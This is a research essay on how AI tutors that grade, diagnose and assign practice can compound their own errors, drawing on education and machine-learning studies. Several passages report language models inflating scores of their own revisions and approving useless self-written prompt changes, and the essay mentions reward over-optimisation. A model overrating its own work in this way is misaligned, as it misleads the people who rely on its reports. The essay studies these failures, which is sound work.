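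In June 2026 Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 69 programs written by AI coding agents from five vendors, and 48 of the programs passed the entry tests. Shape of Code calculates that if the Pascal programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input for 6 inputs, but this happened for 426. For Python the expected number was 57 and the actual number was 424, and for Rust they were 6 and 424.

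All the programmers, human and AI, worked from the same specification, which may have led them into the same mistakes. A shared rubric can mislead graders in the same way. If the writing tutor's rubric equates evidence with quotations, a second model that follows it will also reward an essay stuffed with quotations, even if the model's own errors are completely independent of the first model's.

### A teacher does all these jobs too

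Knight and Leveson's programmers were people, so shared mistakes are not unique to AI. One could also object that teachers have always set tests, marked them and decided what students should practise next. This is a good objection for one student in one year, because an English teacher who undervalues plain prose can do as much harm as a model with the same bias.

Averaging marks from many teachers reduces error when the teachers' errors are independent. Suppose each teacher's error has a standard deviation of 5 points. The average of ten teachers' marks then has an error with a standard deviation of 5/√10, or about 1.6 points. A model that always marks a certain kind of writing 3 points too low is more accurate than the typical teacher on any one essay. But after ten essays, the student's average is still 3 points too low, as it is for similar students in every school that uses the model.

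Teachers share some errors, so these will not average out completely. If the correlation between their errors were 0.1, ten teachers would be worth about five independent markers. Kohli estimates that the ten people who labelled the sentence pairs were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent labellers, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. This probably overstates the human advantage, because the correct answer was whatever most of those people had said, so a mistake that most of them shared would count as correct.

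Wang, Makarova and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence in *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments*. They had three models that are now old (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3) score 141 literature reviews by graduate students writing in a second language. Experienced assessors had already scored the reviews on the same nine criteria. The models generally agreed with one another more closely than the assessors did among themselves, and much more closely than they agreed with the assessors. The lower agreement with the assessors suggests that the models shared some scoring habits, whereas agreement among the models alone could mean that all three were right.

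Differences between teachers also help schools notice errors. If a student gets high marks from one teacher and low marks from the next, someone may ask why. If the same model marks the student's work every year, the school loses that clue. But if somebody does find an error in a shared model, its developer can correct it in every classroom at once.

Researchers call it *algorithmic monoculture* when many decision-makers use the same algorithm, and most of their debate has been about hiring. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan argued in 2021 that employers can make worse choices when they all rely on the same algorithm. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman were concerned that it could shut the same person out of every job. Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg replied that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, because employers still have the same number of jobs to fill, and applicants who get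 offers tend to get several and can choose the job they like best.

Kim and colleagues, including Peng and Garg, tested these arguments in simulations with real résumés and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. With 20 firms using a variety of models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. That figure would have been about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if the firms had chosen at random, and 75% if they had all used the same model. Some of the applicants who got no interview may have been unsuitable rather than wrongly rejected.

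When Kim and colleagues gave each firm one job to fill, firms that all used the same model were less likely to hire the best applicants than firms that used a mixture of models, but the applicants they hired got jobs they liked more. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Under random choice, someone who made 30 applications was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who made one, but only about twice as likely when every firm used the same model. Firms did best when each used a recent model from a different company. Those models' errors were more correlated than those of models chosen at random, but their greater accuracy apparently made up for this.

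Peng and Garg's argument could apply to university admissions, where a place that one applicant loses goes to another, but it does not apply to a tutor's diagnosis of what a student needs to learn. If a model wrongly assigns 10,000 students practice in quoting sources, no other student gains from the mistake.

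## How grading errors carry over into the recommended remedy

In a closed assessment loop, a mark affects what a student learns through several steps. Suppose the imaginary writing tutor gives a student's essay 45 out of 100 for evidence. It puts every student below 50 in a support group and sets that group exercises on quoting sources. After the exercises, the student adds more quotations to the next essay and gets 53, so the tutor moves on to harder work. If the first mark was wrong, the student may have practised the wrong thing, and a second mark from the same tutor is unlikely to reveal the error.

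### Students near the cut-off

When students are sorted into groups by mark, small grading errors matter most near the cut-off. Suppose a student's work deserves 45, the cut-off is 50, and the tutor's grading errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. The tutor then has a 31% chance of overmarking the work by at least 5 points and placing the student in too high a group. If the tutor also adds 6 points to every mark, perhaps because it gives higher marks to writing like its own, the student's average mark rises to 51 and the chance of wrong placement to 54%.

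A school might try to fix this by averaging the marks for several essays. If the random errors are independent, the standard deviation is 5 for an average of four marks and 2.5 for an average of 16.

| Essays averaged | Chance of placing the student too high, no bias | With 6 points added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 54% |
| 4 | 16% | 58% |
| 16 | 2% | 66% |

More marking helps the unbiased tutor place this student correctly, but it makes the biased tutor more likely to place the student wrongly, because averaging does not remove the extra 6 points.

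Bias can also push students below a cut-off. In *Teaching Astronomy with Large Language Models* (2025), two models gave most students lower marks than a human grader. The researchers compared the marks question by question and found that the human had usually missed a real error. The models may therefore have been more accurate, but a cut-off chosen for human marks would still have sent too many students to remedial work.

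A developer can shift marks this much by accident. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and Alshiekh (2026) added a short instruction to grade strictly to the prompts of 17 open models. On one computer science exam, 14 of the models then either had an average error of 8 or more or stopped grading. On a second exam, the instruction made ten models less accurate but improved seven that had been marking too generously. A school that measured its tutor's bias on one exam therefore could not safely subtract the same amount from marks on the next.

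### Weaknesses that the rubric does not name

Even a perfectly accurate grader can prescribe remedies only for the weaknesses its rubric covers. For example, a student may quote sources correctly but never ask whether they are trustworthy. If the rubric has no criterion for judging sources, the student gets a good mark for evidence and no exercise on judging sources. If the weakness does lower a mark, it will be the mark for another criterion, and the tutor will assign exercises on that instead.

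In experiments, whether a language model corrects a fault can depend heavily on whether feedback names it. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on problems in law, mathematics and other subjects, each with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria. When the researchers gave models feedback from only half of the checklist, the models corrected the faults named in the feedback but struggled to find the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro met every criterion on 29.5% of problems at its first attempt. After five attempts, it did so on 75.8% of problems if it could see the whole checklist and 31.3% if it could not.

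Students may do better than this, since learning to check one source might lead them to check others. But a student who trusts the tutor has a reason to ignore whatever it leaves out.

### Remedies that decide what the system sees next

The remedy also affects what evidence the tutor collects. A student who spends two weeks on quotation exercises gives the tutor plenty of data about how well they quote and almost none about how well they judge sources.

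*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proved how badly this can go wrong in a simple case. Each day, software sends a police officer to one of two areas, chosen at random with probability proportional to the crimes already recorded in each. If the officer finds a crime, the software adds it to that area's count. The software gets no new data about the other area.

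Let *x* be area A's share of the recorded crimes, and let λ_A and λ_B be the chances of finding a crime on a visit to each area. The probability that the next recorded crime comes from A is

*x*λ_A / (*x*λ_A + (1 − *x*)λ_B).

If the two areas have the same crime rate, this equals *x*, so the shares have no tendency to return to a half. The software never detects that the areas are alike, and the split it settles on depends on luck and the starting counts. If the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B and the counts start equal, the next recorded crime comes from B with probability 0.11/0.21, or 52.4%. Each crime recorded in B slightly raises B's share, which makes the next visit to B more likely. In the long run the software sends every patrol to B, although A has 47.6% of the crime.

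Crimes reported by residents do not depend on where the officer goes, so they provide an outside check. According to Ensign and colleagues' formula, if these reports are accurate and carry half the weight in the data, A ends up with 46.4% of patrols, close to the correct share. If they carry only 5% of the weight, A gets 29%. The researchers also propose discounting the records that the software's own choices produced. If 90% of patrols go to A, the software would discard 90% of the crimes that officers find there.

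An adaptive tutor meets some of the conditions for this result, because it assigns practice based on a student's past answers and gets new answers mainly from the practice it assigns. But in the police model, a visit that finds no crime leaves the count unchanged, and patrols do not reduce crime. Most tutors count right answers as well as wrong ones, and practice usually helps, so a run of correct answers on quoting lowers the student's estimated need for more practice. A tutor that only added up mistakes could get stuck on one skill, but a well-designed one is more likely to stop testing a skill too soon.

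Choosing questions based on a student's past answers can also improve a test. In *CodeGENCAT*, Feng, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) had a language model predict the code a student would write for each possible question, then used those predictions to pick the next one. Early in a test, this method predicted real students' other answers better than existing methods did. The system corrects its estimate with the student's actual answer each time, and test programs, not the model, grade the code by checking whether it works.

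### When the tutor stops asking

Many tutoring systems decide when to stop with *Bayesian knowledge tracing*. The system keeps an estimate *p* of the probability that a student has mastered a skill. It also uses a slip rate *s* (how often students who have mastered the skill answer wrongly) and a guess rate *g* (how often students who have not mastered it answer correctly). After a correct answer, the estimate becomes

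*p*′ = *p*(1 − *s*) / (*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*g*),

and after a wrong answer it becomes

*p*′ = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *g*)).

The student may also have learned something from the attempt. If *t* is the chance of mastering the skill on each attempt, the estimate before the next question is *p*′ + (1 − *p*′)*t*. Practice traditionally stops once the estimate reaches 0.95.

Suppose *p* starts at 0.3, with a slip rate of 0.1, a guess rate of 0.2 and a learning chance of 0.1. Three correct answers raise the estimate to 0.69, 0.92 and then 0.98, so practice stops. A student who has not mastered the skill, and learns nothing during practice, would guess three answers in a row correctly only 0.8% of the time. But if a lenient grader also accepts 30% of wrong answers, each of this student's answers has a 44% chance of being marked correct, and three in a row are marked correct 8.5% of the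 time. A system that accounted for the leniency would require five correct answers instead of three. To measure the leniency, someone else would have to mark a sample of the answers.

Once practice stops, the tutor collects no more answers on that skill, so it is unlikely to discover its mistake. *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (2026) notes that missing answers can also bias research estimates of how quickly students learn, because fast learners reach the cut-off sooner and contribute fewer attempts to a tutor's records.

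The meaning of a mastery cut-off depends on the method that produces the score. In *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models*, Meng, Zhang and Lin (2026) applied a cut-off of 0.80 to records of American students practising mathematics. Students would have advanced in 88.9% of cases under Bayesian knowledge tracing, which estimates the chance of mastery, but in only 11.3% under a neural network, which estimates the chance that the next answer will be right. A company that switched between these methods and kept its cut-off would greatly change how much practice students got.

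Raising the cut-off does not reliably solve the problem either. Meng and colleagues cite a randomized trial of the tutoring system ALEKS in which a stricter rule modestly improved what students remembered. But in their own data, stricter cut-offs did not reliably narrow gaps in later performance, and students with strong records advanced up to 3.26 times as often as those with weak ones.

### A strict grader and ever easier work

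Some AI tutors adjust the difficulty of exercises to keep a student's success rate steady. Kamalov, Sulieman and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning*, studied what happens when the grader rejects more correct answers from one group, such as students who write non-standard English. The tutor records too few successes and assigns easier work. The students then succeed, which seems to confirm that they needed the easier work.

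Kamalov and colleagues prove that grading errors below a certain rate only lead to students getting easier work. Above that rate, the work is too easy to teach them anything, and their ability declines as they forget.

The threshold can be surprisingly low. In their model, ability and difficulty both run from 0 to 1, and the chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(−0.7*d*)), where *d* is ability minus difficulty. Suppose the tutor aims for a recorded success rate of 50%, but the grader rejects 5% of correct answers. The student must then actually answer 52.6% of questions correctly, which requires work with a difficulty 0.15 below the student's ability. In the version used for the proof, students learn only from work within 0.12 of their ability, so this student stops learning.

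The 5% figure is realistic for at least one grader. Kamalov and colleagues tested three open models on matched answers, and the worst model wrongly rejected answers from the affected group 5 percentage points more often.

The factor of 0.7 is harder to defend. With it, even the most able student gets the easiest question right only 67% of the time, so the tutor has to make the work much easier to raise success slightly. With a factor of 7, the same grading error would lower the difficulty by only 0.015, which would do little harm. The researchers simulated 10,000 learners but have not tested the idea on real ones. The simulation does support the easy precaution of occasionally giving students harder work to see whether they can do it.

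### Trials of automated writing feedback

Advice based on imperfect grading may still help students write better. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative recent trial. In an economics course with 354 students, a program based on GPT-4o checked essay drafts against a detailed rubric and suggested comments to the teaching assistants, who could use, edit or ignore them. Students got this AI-assisted feedback on one essay and purely human feedback on the other.

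Revised drafts scored about 5 percentage points higher with the AI's help, an effect size of 0.50. But GPT-4o produced those scores, using the same rubric and procedure used to generate the suggestions. Students also took a test of the economics in each essay, and people graded it without knowing which feedback each student had received. The average was 59% with AI help and 56% without. More of the scores without AI help came from the second test, on which everyone did much worse, and this imbalance is large enough to explain the gap. After adjusting for the test and other factors, Lu and colleagues found no significant difference.

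That adjustment held the quality of the revised draft constant, which could have hidden any learning that came from writing a better draft. But such learning would have added less than half a percentage point, by the study's estimates.

At least some of the improvement in the drafts was probably real, since an expert who checked 60 essays agreed with GPT-4o on 84.6% of 2,100 judgments. But the remaining errors could account for part of a 5-point gain if they favoured essays revised on the AI's advice. Lu and colleagues suggest that students learned no more because each essay let them practise each idea only about once. Students may also have followed specific suggestions without understanding why they were right.

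Other trials point to gains in writing but do not settle whether those gains last. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) describes an experiment by Meyer and colleagues with 459 tenth-grade students learning English. Feedback from a language model improved their revisions by an effect size of 0.19, compared with no feedback. The effect on students' opinions of how useful the feedback was reached 1.19, so those opinions would have been a poor guide to how much their writing improved. *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (2025) cites a trial in which trainee teachers wrote better texts with feedback from ChatGPT than with fixed comments written by experts. The ChatGPT group also spent longer on the feedback and wrote more, so extra effort may explain some of the benefit.

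The gains in these trials were in texts that people wrote with feedback available. They are good evidence that automated feedback can improve a draft, but not that students later write better without it. In the trial that measured both, the benefit appeared in the AI's scores for the drafts but not in the human-graded test.

### Models that revise their own work

A language model can also prescribe changes to its own writing. In their paper *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had models translate sentences into English, criticize the translations and revise them over ten rounds. The models scored each version from −25 to 0, where 0 is perfect. For translations from Yoruba, GPT-4 initially scored its work 8.06 points higher than a human rater did, and by the tenth round the gap was 14.6 points. The rater found no measurable improvement. In one example, GPT-4 gave its second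 revision a perfect score, while the rater gave it −11, the same as the original.

The procedure would have inflated scores even without favouritism, because it kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version. If a model writes 11 equally good versions and scores each with some random error, the highest score will be about 1.6 standard deviations above the average. Revision did help GPT-3.5 at first in a task that required a text to include about 30 given concepts, although the model's own scores rose faster than its performance.

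Those models are now old, but newer ones have had similar trouble. In *RefineBench*, five rounds of unguided revision changed models' scores by between −2.5 and +2.6 percentage points. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), the open model GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate as it revised its solutions, whereas a majority vote among separate attempts made it more accurate. *GIER* (2025) had more success by telling models what a good answer should contain, but most of the gains came in the first three rounds.

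Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, tested a nearly closed loop. Each model rewrote its own system prompt, the standing instructions that shape every answer, then wrote its own test questions, judged the results and decided whether to keep the new prompt. Stroganov then had five models answer some of their test questions again under the old and new prompts. The same model judged the answers without knowing which prompt had produced each one, and a verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers was reversed.

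| Model | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The models had approved all of these changes as improvements. Most of the Claude models' wins came from their first change, when the old prompt was empty. Grok once added "health literacy" to a list and called the result "a genuine step forward". The numbers are small, and a model judging itself may miss real differences. Still, hiding which answer was new exposed many of the false improvements without an outside grader.

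Claude Opus also discarded 72% of the prompts it drafted across all of Stroganov's experiments, while GPT-4o discarded 4%. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to its 101st version, and GPT-4o still had not ended it.

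## Score gains that disappear on an outside test

Like the models that approved useless changes to their own prompts, an AI tutor can overestimate an improvement. A student's score can rise more than their writing improves if the tutor's exercises build a skill that counts for more in its rubric than in good writing.

### Practising what the rubric rewards

Suppose an essay's true quality depends on its argument and its style, each on a scale from 0 to 100:

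quality = 0.8 × argument + 0.2 × style.

The tutor's rubric gives style much more weight, perhaps because style is easier to score:

rubric score = 0.3 × argument + 0.7 × style.

A student has ten hours to practise, which is enough to add 10 points to one of the two skills.

| Ten hours spent on | Gain in rubric score | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 7 | 2 |
| Argument | 3 | 8 |

A tutor that picks whichever exercises most raise the scores it gives will assign style practice. The student gains 4 more rubric points than argument practice would have given, but 6 fewer points of quality. Splitting the time doesn't change the tutor's preference, because each hour moved from argument to style adds 0.4 points to the rubric score and reduces the gain in quality by 0.6. Nobody has cheated and the student's style has improved, but 5 points of the 7-point rise after ten hours on style are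 score inflation, a rise in the score beyond the rise in ability.

The usual check on a grader, comparing its scores with a trusted measure of quality, could easily miss this. Suppose argument and style vary equally among students and have a correlation of 0.6. The rubric score then has a correlation of 0.88 with true quality, which most schools would find reassuring. If every student spends ten hours on style, every rubric score rises by 7 and the true quality of every essay rises by 2. The correlation is still 0.88 because the gains are the same for every student.

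An article in Education Next, an American education journal, makes the same point about schools. If every school spends three weeks preparing for a test, the scores will still separate strong students from weak ones, but that class time will have gone to activities that build few lasting skills.

### Effort and incomplete measures

Economists have studied the same problem in pay. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) model a worker who divides effort among several tasks. The worker chooses a list of efforts *t* at a personal cost *C*(*t*), and the employer gets a benefit *B*(*t*). The employer may be unable to observe the benefit, and instead sees measures *x* = μ(*t*) + *e*, where *e* is random error. If the wage is a fixed sum plus α for each unit of *x*, the worker chooses the efforts that maximize

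α · μ(*t*) − *C*(*t*).

The employer's benefit *B*(*t*) does not appear in this expression, so a worker who cares only about pay and effort will ignore whatever the measures leave out. Holmstrom and Milgrom mostly consider workers whose costs depend on the total attention they give their tasks. For such workers, a bigger bonus for one task draws attention away from the others.

Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and communication. The model partly supports these critics by showing that a fixed salary can be better than a bonus, even when the scores are accurate and teachers respond strongly to money. The case for rewarding one activity weakens as competing activities become harder to measure.

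That result depends on teachers doing a reasonable amount of everything without a bonus. If they would otherwise do very little, a bonus that distorts their effort might be better than none. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing the work, so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest.

In the rubric example, the tutor measures both skills but gives them the wrong weights. A related calculation shows how much this can cost. Suppose raising a skill by *t* points takes effort worth *t*²/2 points of quality. A student who works for rubric points will improve argument and style in the ratio 3 to 7, whereas quality calls for 8 to 2. Even if the tutor sets the reward for each rubric point at the best possible level, the gain in quality minus the cost of effort is only

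(0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7)² / ((0.8² + 0.2²)(0.3² + 0.7²)) = 0.37

of what the student would achieve by working directly for quality. A larger reward makes the student work harder at the wrong mixture of skills. AI developers run into a similar problem, which they call reward over-optimisation, when they train a model to score well with an imperfect grader.

### Fifty evaluations of tutoring software

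Researchers can compare a real tutoring program's effects on different tests, though they have no formula for its true quality. *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Kulik and Fletcher, 2016) combined 50 controlled evaluations of programs that give hints and feedback while a student works through a problem. These programs predate today's language models. Tutored students did better than conventionally taught students in 46 of the 50 evaluations, and the median effect size was 0.66. Results varied greatly with the kind of test.

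| Test used | Evaluations | Average effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Locally developed | 38 | 0.73 |
| Both kinds | 3 | 0.45 |
| Standardized | 9 | 0.13 |

If scores follow a normal distribution, an effect of 0.73 would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 77th. An effect of 0.13 would move the same student only to the 55th.

Kulik and Fletcher argue that standardized tests can miss what a program taught, and they do not conclude that the programs failed. Cognitive Tutor, the mathematics program in 15 of the evaluations, taught students to solve problems, but the standardized tests were multiple-choice and mostly required students to recognize answers. The review also left out evaluations whose tests reused questions from the teaching materials, so memorized answers are unlikely to explain the 0.73.

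The 38 evaluations with local tests differed from the nine with standardized tests in other ways. Most of the standardized tests came from large evaluations of Cognitive Tutor's algebra course in American schools. Across the review, the type of test correlated with study size (0.60), subject (0.62) and grade level (−0.59). Large programs may also be harder to run well. In one evaluation with about 10,000 students each year, the effect on a standardized test was −0.06 in teachers' first year with Cognitive Tutor and 0.20 the next year. Some of the gap between 0.73 and 0.13 may therefore come from these differences rather than from the tests.

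Three evaluations of Cognitive Tutor avoid most of these complications because they used both kinds of test.

| Evaluation | Effect on local problem-solving test | Effect on multiple-choice test |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra, grade 9 (1997) | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| Pre-algebra, grade 7 (2001) | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Pre-algebra, grade 8 (2002) | 0.28 | 0.13 |

The average gap here is 0.44, compared with 0.60 across the whole review. With only three evaluations, the evidence is limited, but it suggests that the choice of test matters a great deal. It can't show why, because the tests differed in format as well as authorship. Students may have learned a kind of problem-solving that multiple-choice questions don't measure, or they may have become used to the problems in Cognitive Tutor.

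The choice of test also explains why reviews of Cognitive Tutor contradicted one another. According to Kulik and Fletcher, the early reviews that reported large gains used only local tests, and the later ones that found little or no gain used only standardized tests.

Some local tests were demanding and independent. The largest effects in the review, 1.97 and 3.18, came from a digital tutor for US Navy information technology staff. Outsiders developed the tests, which included a four-hour written paper and a half-hour oral exam before a review board. In the second evaluation, teams also handled real requests for technical help. The tutored sailors did much better although their course was less than half as long. The two evaluations had only 40 and 24 participants, but they show that a test can fit a course closely and still be a good measure of whether people can do the job.

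### Tests of what only one group learned

A close fit between the test and the lessons is a bigger problem when the comparison group never had a chance to learn the material. Slavin and Madden (2009), in *Measures Inherent to Treatments in Program Effectiveness Reviews*, give the example of a study of Latin lessons, where students who take Latin will obviously do better on a Latin test than students who don't. If the effect were 2.0 on the Latin test and zero on an English vocabulary test, a review that averaged the two would report an effect of 1.0, even though the lessons did nothing for English vocabulary.

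Slavin and Madden call the Latin test *treatment-inherent*, because it measures content that only the treated group studied. A *treatment-independent* test covers content that both groups studied. They looked for treatment-inherent tests in studies that the What Works Clearinghouse, the US government's reviewer of education research, had accepted. In mathematics, the average effect was 0.45 on treatment-inherent tests and −0.03 on treatment-independent ones. In reading, the figures were 0.51 and 0.06. The gaps were about the same within the ten studies that used both kinds of test, so differences between studies do not explain them.

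Leaders of the Clearinghouse had defended including such tests by arguing that tests match what was taught to varying degrees, with no clear cutoff. Slavin and Madden reply that a few rules can usually identify which tests are treatment-inherent. If only the treated group studied a skill, every test of that skill is treatment-inherent, even a standardized one. A test written by the program's developer or the researchers is acceptable only if both groups studied the same content. A test is also treatment-inherent if it uses an unusual format that only the treated group has practised.

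Under the last rule, an AI tutor's own essay test would probably be treatment-inherent, because only its students have practised writing for its grader. Some older products came close to this arrangement. Studies of Accelerated Reader and Accelerated Math routinely measured students' progress with STAR, a computerized test that the programs also used to check progress.

The same test can be fair in one comparison and unfair in another. A 2001 study of Daisy Quest, a program that teaches young children to hear the separate sounds in words, had three groups. One used Daisy Quest, one learned the same skills from a teacher, and one used mathematics and drawing software. On tests specific to Daisy Quest's content, the program had an effect of 0.85 compared with the mathematics and drawing group, and −0.46 compared with the teacher's group. The program taught children something, but apparently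 less than a teacher would have.

### Later comparisons

Larger reviews have since found the same pattern, usually with a smaller gap. Wolf and Harbatkin (2023) compared tests written by people with a possible stake in a program with tests written by people who had none. According to a summary by the education website EdCentral, they used 1,553 effect sizes from 373 studies. Effects were larger on tests written by people with a possible stake, and neither study quality nor how faithfully schools had run the programs explained the difference. The two kinds of test seemed to measure largely different things. When both appeared in the same study, the gap in effect size was between 0.24 and 0.32.

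In *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*, Gilbert and Soland (2026) analysed students' answers to individual questions in 32 randomized trials. The average effect was 0.10 on independent tests and 0.14 higher on researchers' own tests. Few trials used both kinds of test, so other differences between the trials may have affected the gap.

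*Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?* (Leite, Zhang and colleagues, November 2025) is less conclusive. This review combined 18 randomized experiments in American schools and found an average effect of 0.48 on researchers' tests and 0.20 on standardized ones. But only 16 of the 77 results came from researchers' tests, and the 95% interval around 0.48 ran from −0.15 to 1.12, so the gap could be due to chance. Leite and colleagues also note that a 2014 review by Ma and colleagues found almost identical effects on the two kinds of test.

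The estimate for standardized tests is much more precise, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.23. This is good evidence that these programs taught students something that outside tests can detect. It is only weak evidence about current AI tutors, because the literature search covered 2011 to 2021 and half the results came from a single reading program.

Timing may also contribute to the gap. In the same review, the average effect was 0.46 on tests given immediately after the program and 0.16 on tests given at the end of the school year. If researchers tend to give their own tests right away, while schools give standardized tests in the spring, the effects on researchers' tests may be larger partly because they include learning that students later forgot. A tutor that tests students two weeks after its exercises would also miss what they forget later.

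### What happened when schools' scores counted

The trials compared programs on tests that usually had few consequences for teachers. Campbell's law predicts larger distortions when people's jobs or reputations depend on the scores, and some of the best evidence for this comes from American school accountability.

In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement* (1991), Daniel Koretz, Robert Linn and colleagues studied a large school district that had changed its standardized test. When the district introduced the new test, third-graders' average mathematics score fell by about half a school year, then climbed back to its old level over the next few years. The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of third-graders, whose teachers had been preparing them for the new one. These students scored about half a school year lower than third-graders had when the old test still counted.

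Teachers had probably adapted their lessons to whichever test was in use. A harder new test could explain the initial fall in scores, but it would not easily explain the low scores on the old test, which had not changed. Students did know some mathematics, but part of each rise applied only to the test their teachers had prepared them for.

The gap was even wider in Kentucky in the early 1990s. Fourth-grade reading scores on the state's new test rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in two years. Kentucky's fourth-graders showed essentially no improvement on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test that samples students in every state.

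In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (2000), Stephen Klein and colleagues at the research organization RAND compared results on the same national assessment with results on Texas's state test. Texas reported large gains in the 1990s on the state test, where schools had strong incentives to raise scores. Gains on the national assessment were generally much smaller, and Texas clearly improved more than the country as a whole only in fourth-grade mathematics. The score gap between white students and Black and Hispanic students narrowed quickly on the state test but grew slightly on the national one.

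The national assessment is an imperfect check on the state scores because it covers somewhat different material and students have little reason to try hard on it. Low effort would lower scores every year, so it could explain a difference in gains only if effort had changed over time. The difference in content is a more serious objection, because Texas may have improved its teaching of topics that the national test barely covered. But parents and politicians took the state scores as evidence that students were better at reading and mathematics in general, and the national results supported that claim much less.

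### Telling useful alignment from over-alignment

Gilbert and Soland call a test *under-aligned* if it misses too much of what a program taught, and *over-aligned* if its match with the teaching produces gains that do not carry over to other reasonable tests of the same skill. An essay test may be over-aligned because students have practised its topics, learned phrases that earn marks or found out what its grader scores highly.

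Comparing gains on two tests of the same skill gives some evidence, but a smaller gain on the outside test could mean either that the program's own test is over-aligned or that the outside test is under-aligned. Students' answers to individual questions can help show which is true. Suppose a program produces an average effect of 0.3 on a 20-question test. If students have improved at the skill, most questions should show some gain. But the average would also be 0.3 if three questions showed a gain of 2 and the other 17 showed none, and then a different set of questions might show no gain.

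Halpin, in *Statistical Methods and Sensitivity Analyses*, reports that the same intervention had an effect of 0.30 on researchers' tests and 0.05 on independent ones. Effects specific to particular questions accounted for 68% of the gap. Most of the extra gain on the researchers' tests was therefore specific to the questions they had chosen, and would not carry over to a test of the same skill with different questions.

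Gilbert and Soland found a much weaker result across their 32 trials. Effects varied more from question to question on researchers' tests, with an average standard deviation of 0.20 compared with 0.10 on independent tests. But allowing for this variation reduced the gap between the two kinds of test only from 0.14 to 0.12. The two analyses used different methods, so it is unclear how much of the usual gap comes from a few unusually responsive questions.

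Gains that vary widely between questions do not prove that anyone taught to the test. In one of the trials, the average effect on a vocabulary test was about 0.5, but the effect on the word "settle" was more than 3, even though the program had reportedly not taught that word directly. Similar gains on every question do not prove general learning either, because scores on all the questions will rise together if a tutor drills every one.

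A comparison group that studied the same content in a different way can provide clearer evidence, as it did for Daisy Quest, because a test closely matched to that content is fair to both groups. Delaying the test can also make the comparison fair. In some studies, kindergartners learned to recognize the sounds in words a year before other children did. A test at the end of kindergarten favoured the children taught early. By the end of first grade every child had been taught to read, so a reading test could show whether the early start had any lasting benefit.

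To check the writing tutor's results, a school could set essays on a new topic and have them scored by people who don't know which students used the tutor. If the tutor's students also argue better in those essays, its narrow exercises on evidence were probably useful. If they only quote more, their scores on the tutor's rubric overstated their progress.

Scores alone cannot show whether a skill is worth teaching. As Slavin and Madden point out, a gain on a test of new content shows only that students learned some of what they were taught. A school could reasonably count more quotations as success if it values quotation for its own sake, but not if it wants better arguments.

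Reviewers who can't investigate every test in this way sometimes use a strict rule instead. The standards of Evidence for ESSA (2026), an American website that rates school programs, exclude any test made by a program's developers or by the researchers studying it, and any test of content that only the treated group studied. This rule would exclude an AI tutor's report on its own students. But it could exclude a well-designed problem-solving test like those on which Cognitive Tutor did best, and with it evidence of real learning that multiple-choice questions had missed.

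## Models trained on their own questions and grades

A closed loop can also train a language model. The remedy is then a change to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers. If the same model grades the next test, the remedy also changes the grader.

In one round, the model writes questions and answers each of them several times. It then scores the answers, either with a rubric or by treating its most common answer as correct. Finally, a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the size of the change depends on each answer's *advantage*:

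advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of scores,

calculated over all the answers to the same question. Suppose a model answers a mathematics question ten times and gets 12 in six of them. A vote gives those six a score of 1 and the other four a score of 0. The average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each 12 has an advantage of 0.82 and every other answer has −1.22. If the right answer was 15, and two of the attempts had found it, the model is now less likely to find it again.

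### From human feedback to self-rewarding models

Developers first trained chatbots on people's choices between pairs of answers. Such choices are expensive to collect, so developers used them to train a *reward model*, which predicts what people would prefer and can score any number of new answers. In 2022 Anthropic replaced some of the human choices with choices made by a language model that followed written principles.

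In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B to prefer those of its own answers to which it had given the highest scores on a five-point rubric. The first three points, reproduced in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), were for relevance, coverage and usefulness. After three rounds, the model outranked Claude 2 and an early GPT-4 on a public leaderboard, AlpacaEval 2.0, and had become better at grading. But a GPT-4 model graded the answers for that leaderboard, so the ranking reflected a model's judgment. According to *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), such self-rewarding methods did poorly in mathematics, where a relevant and thorough answer can still be wrong.

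### Reward over-optimisation

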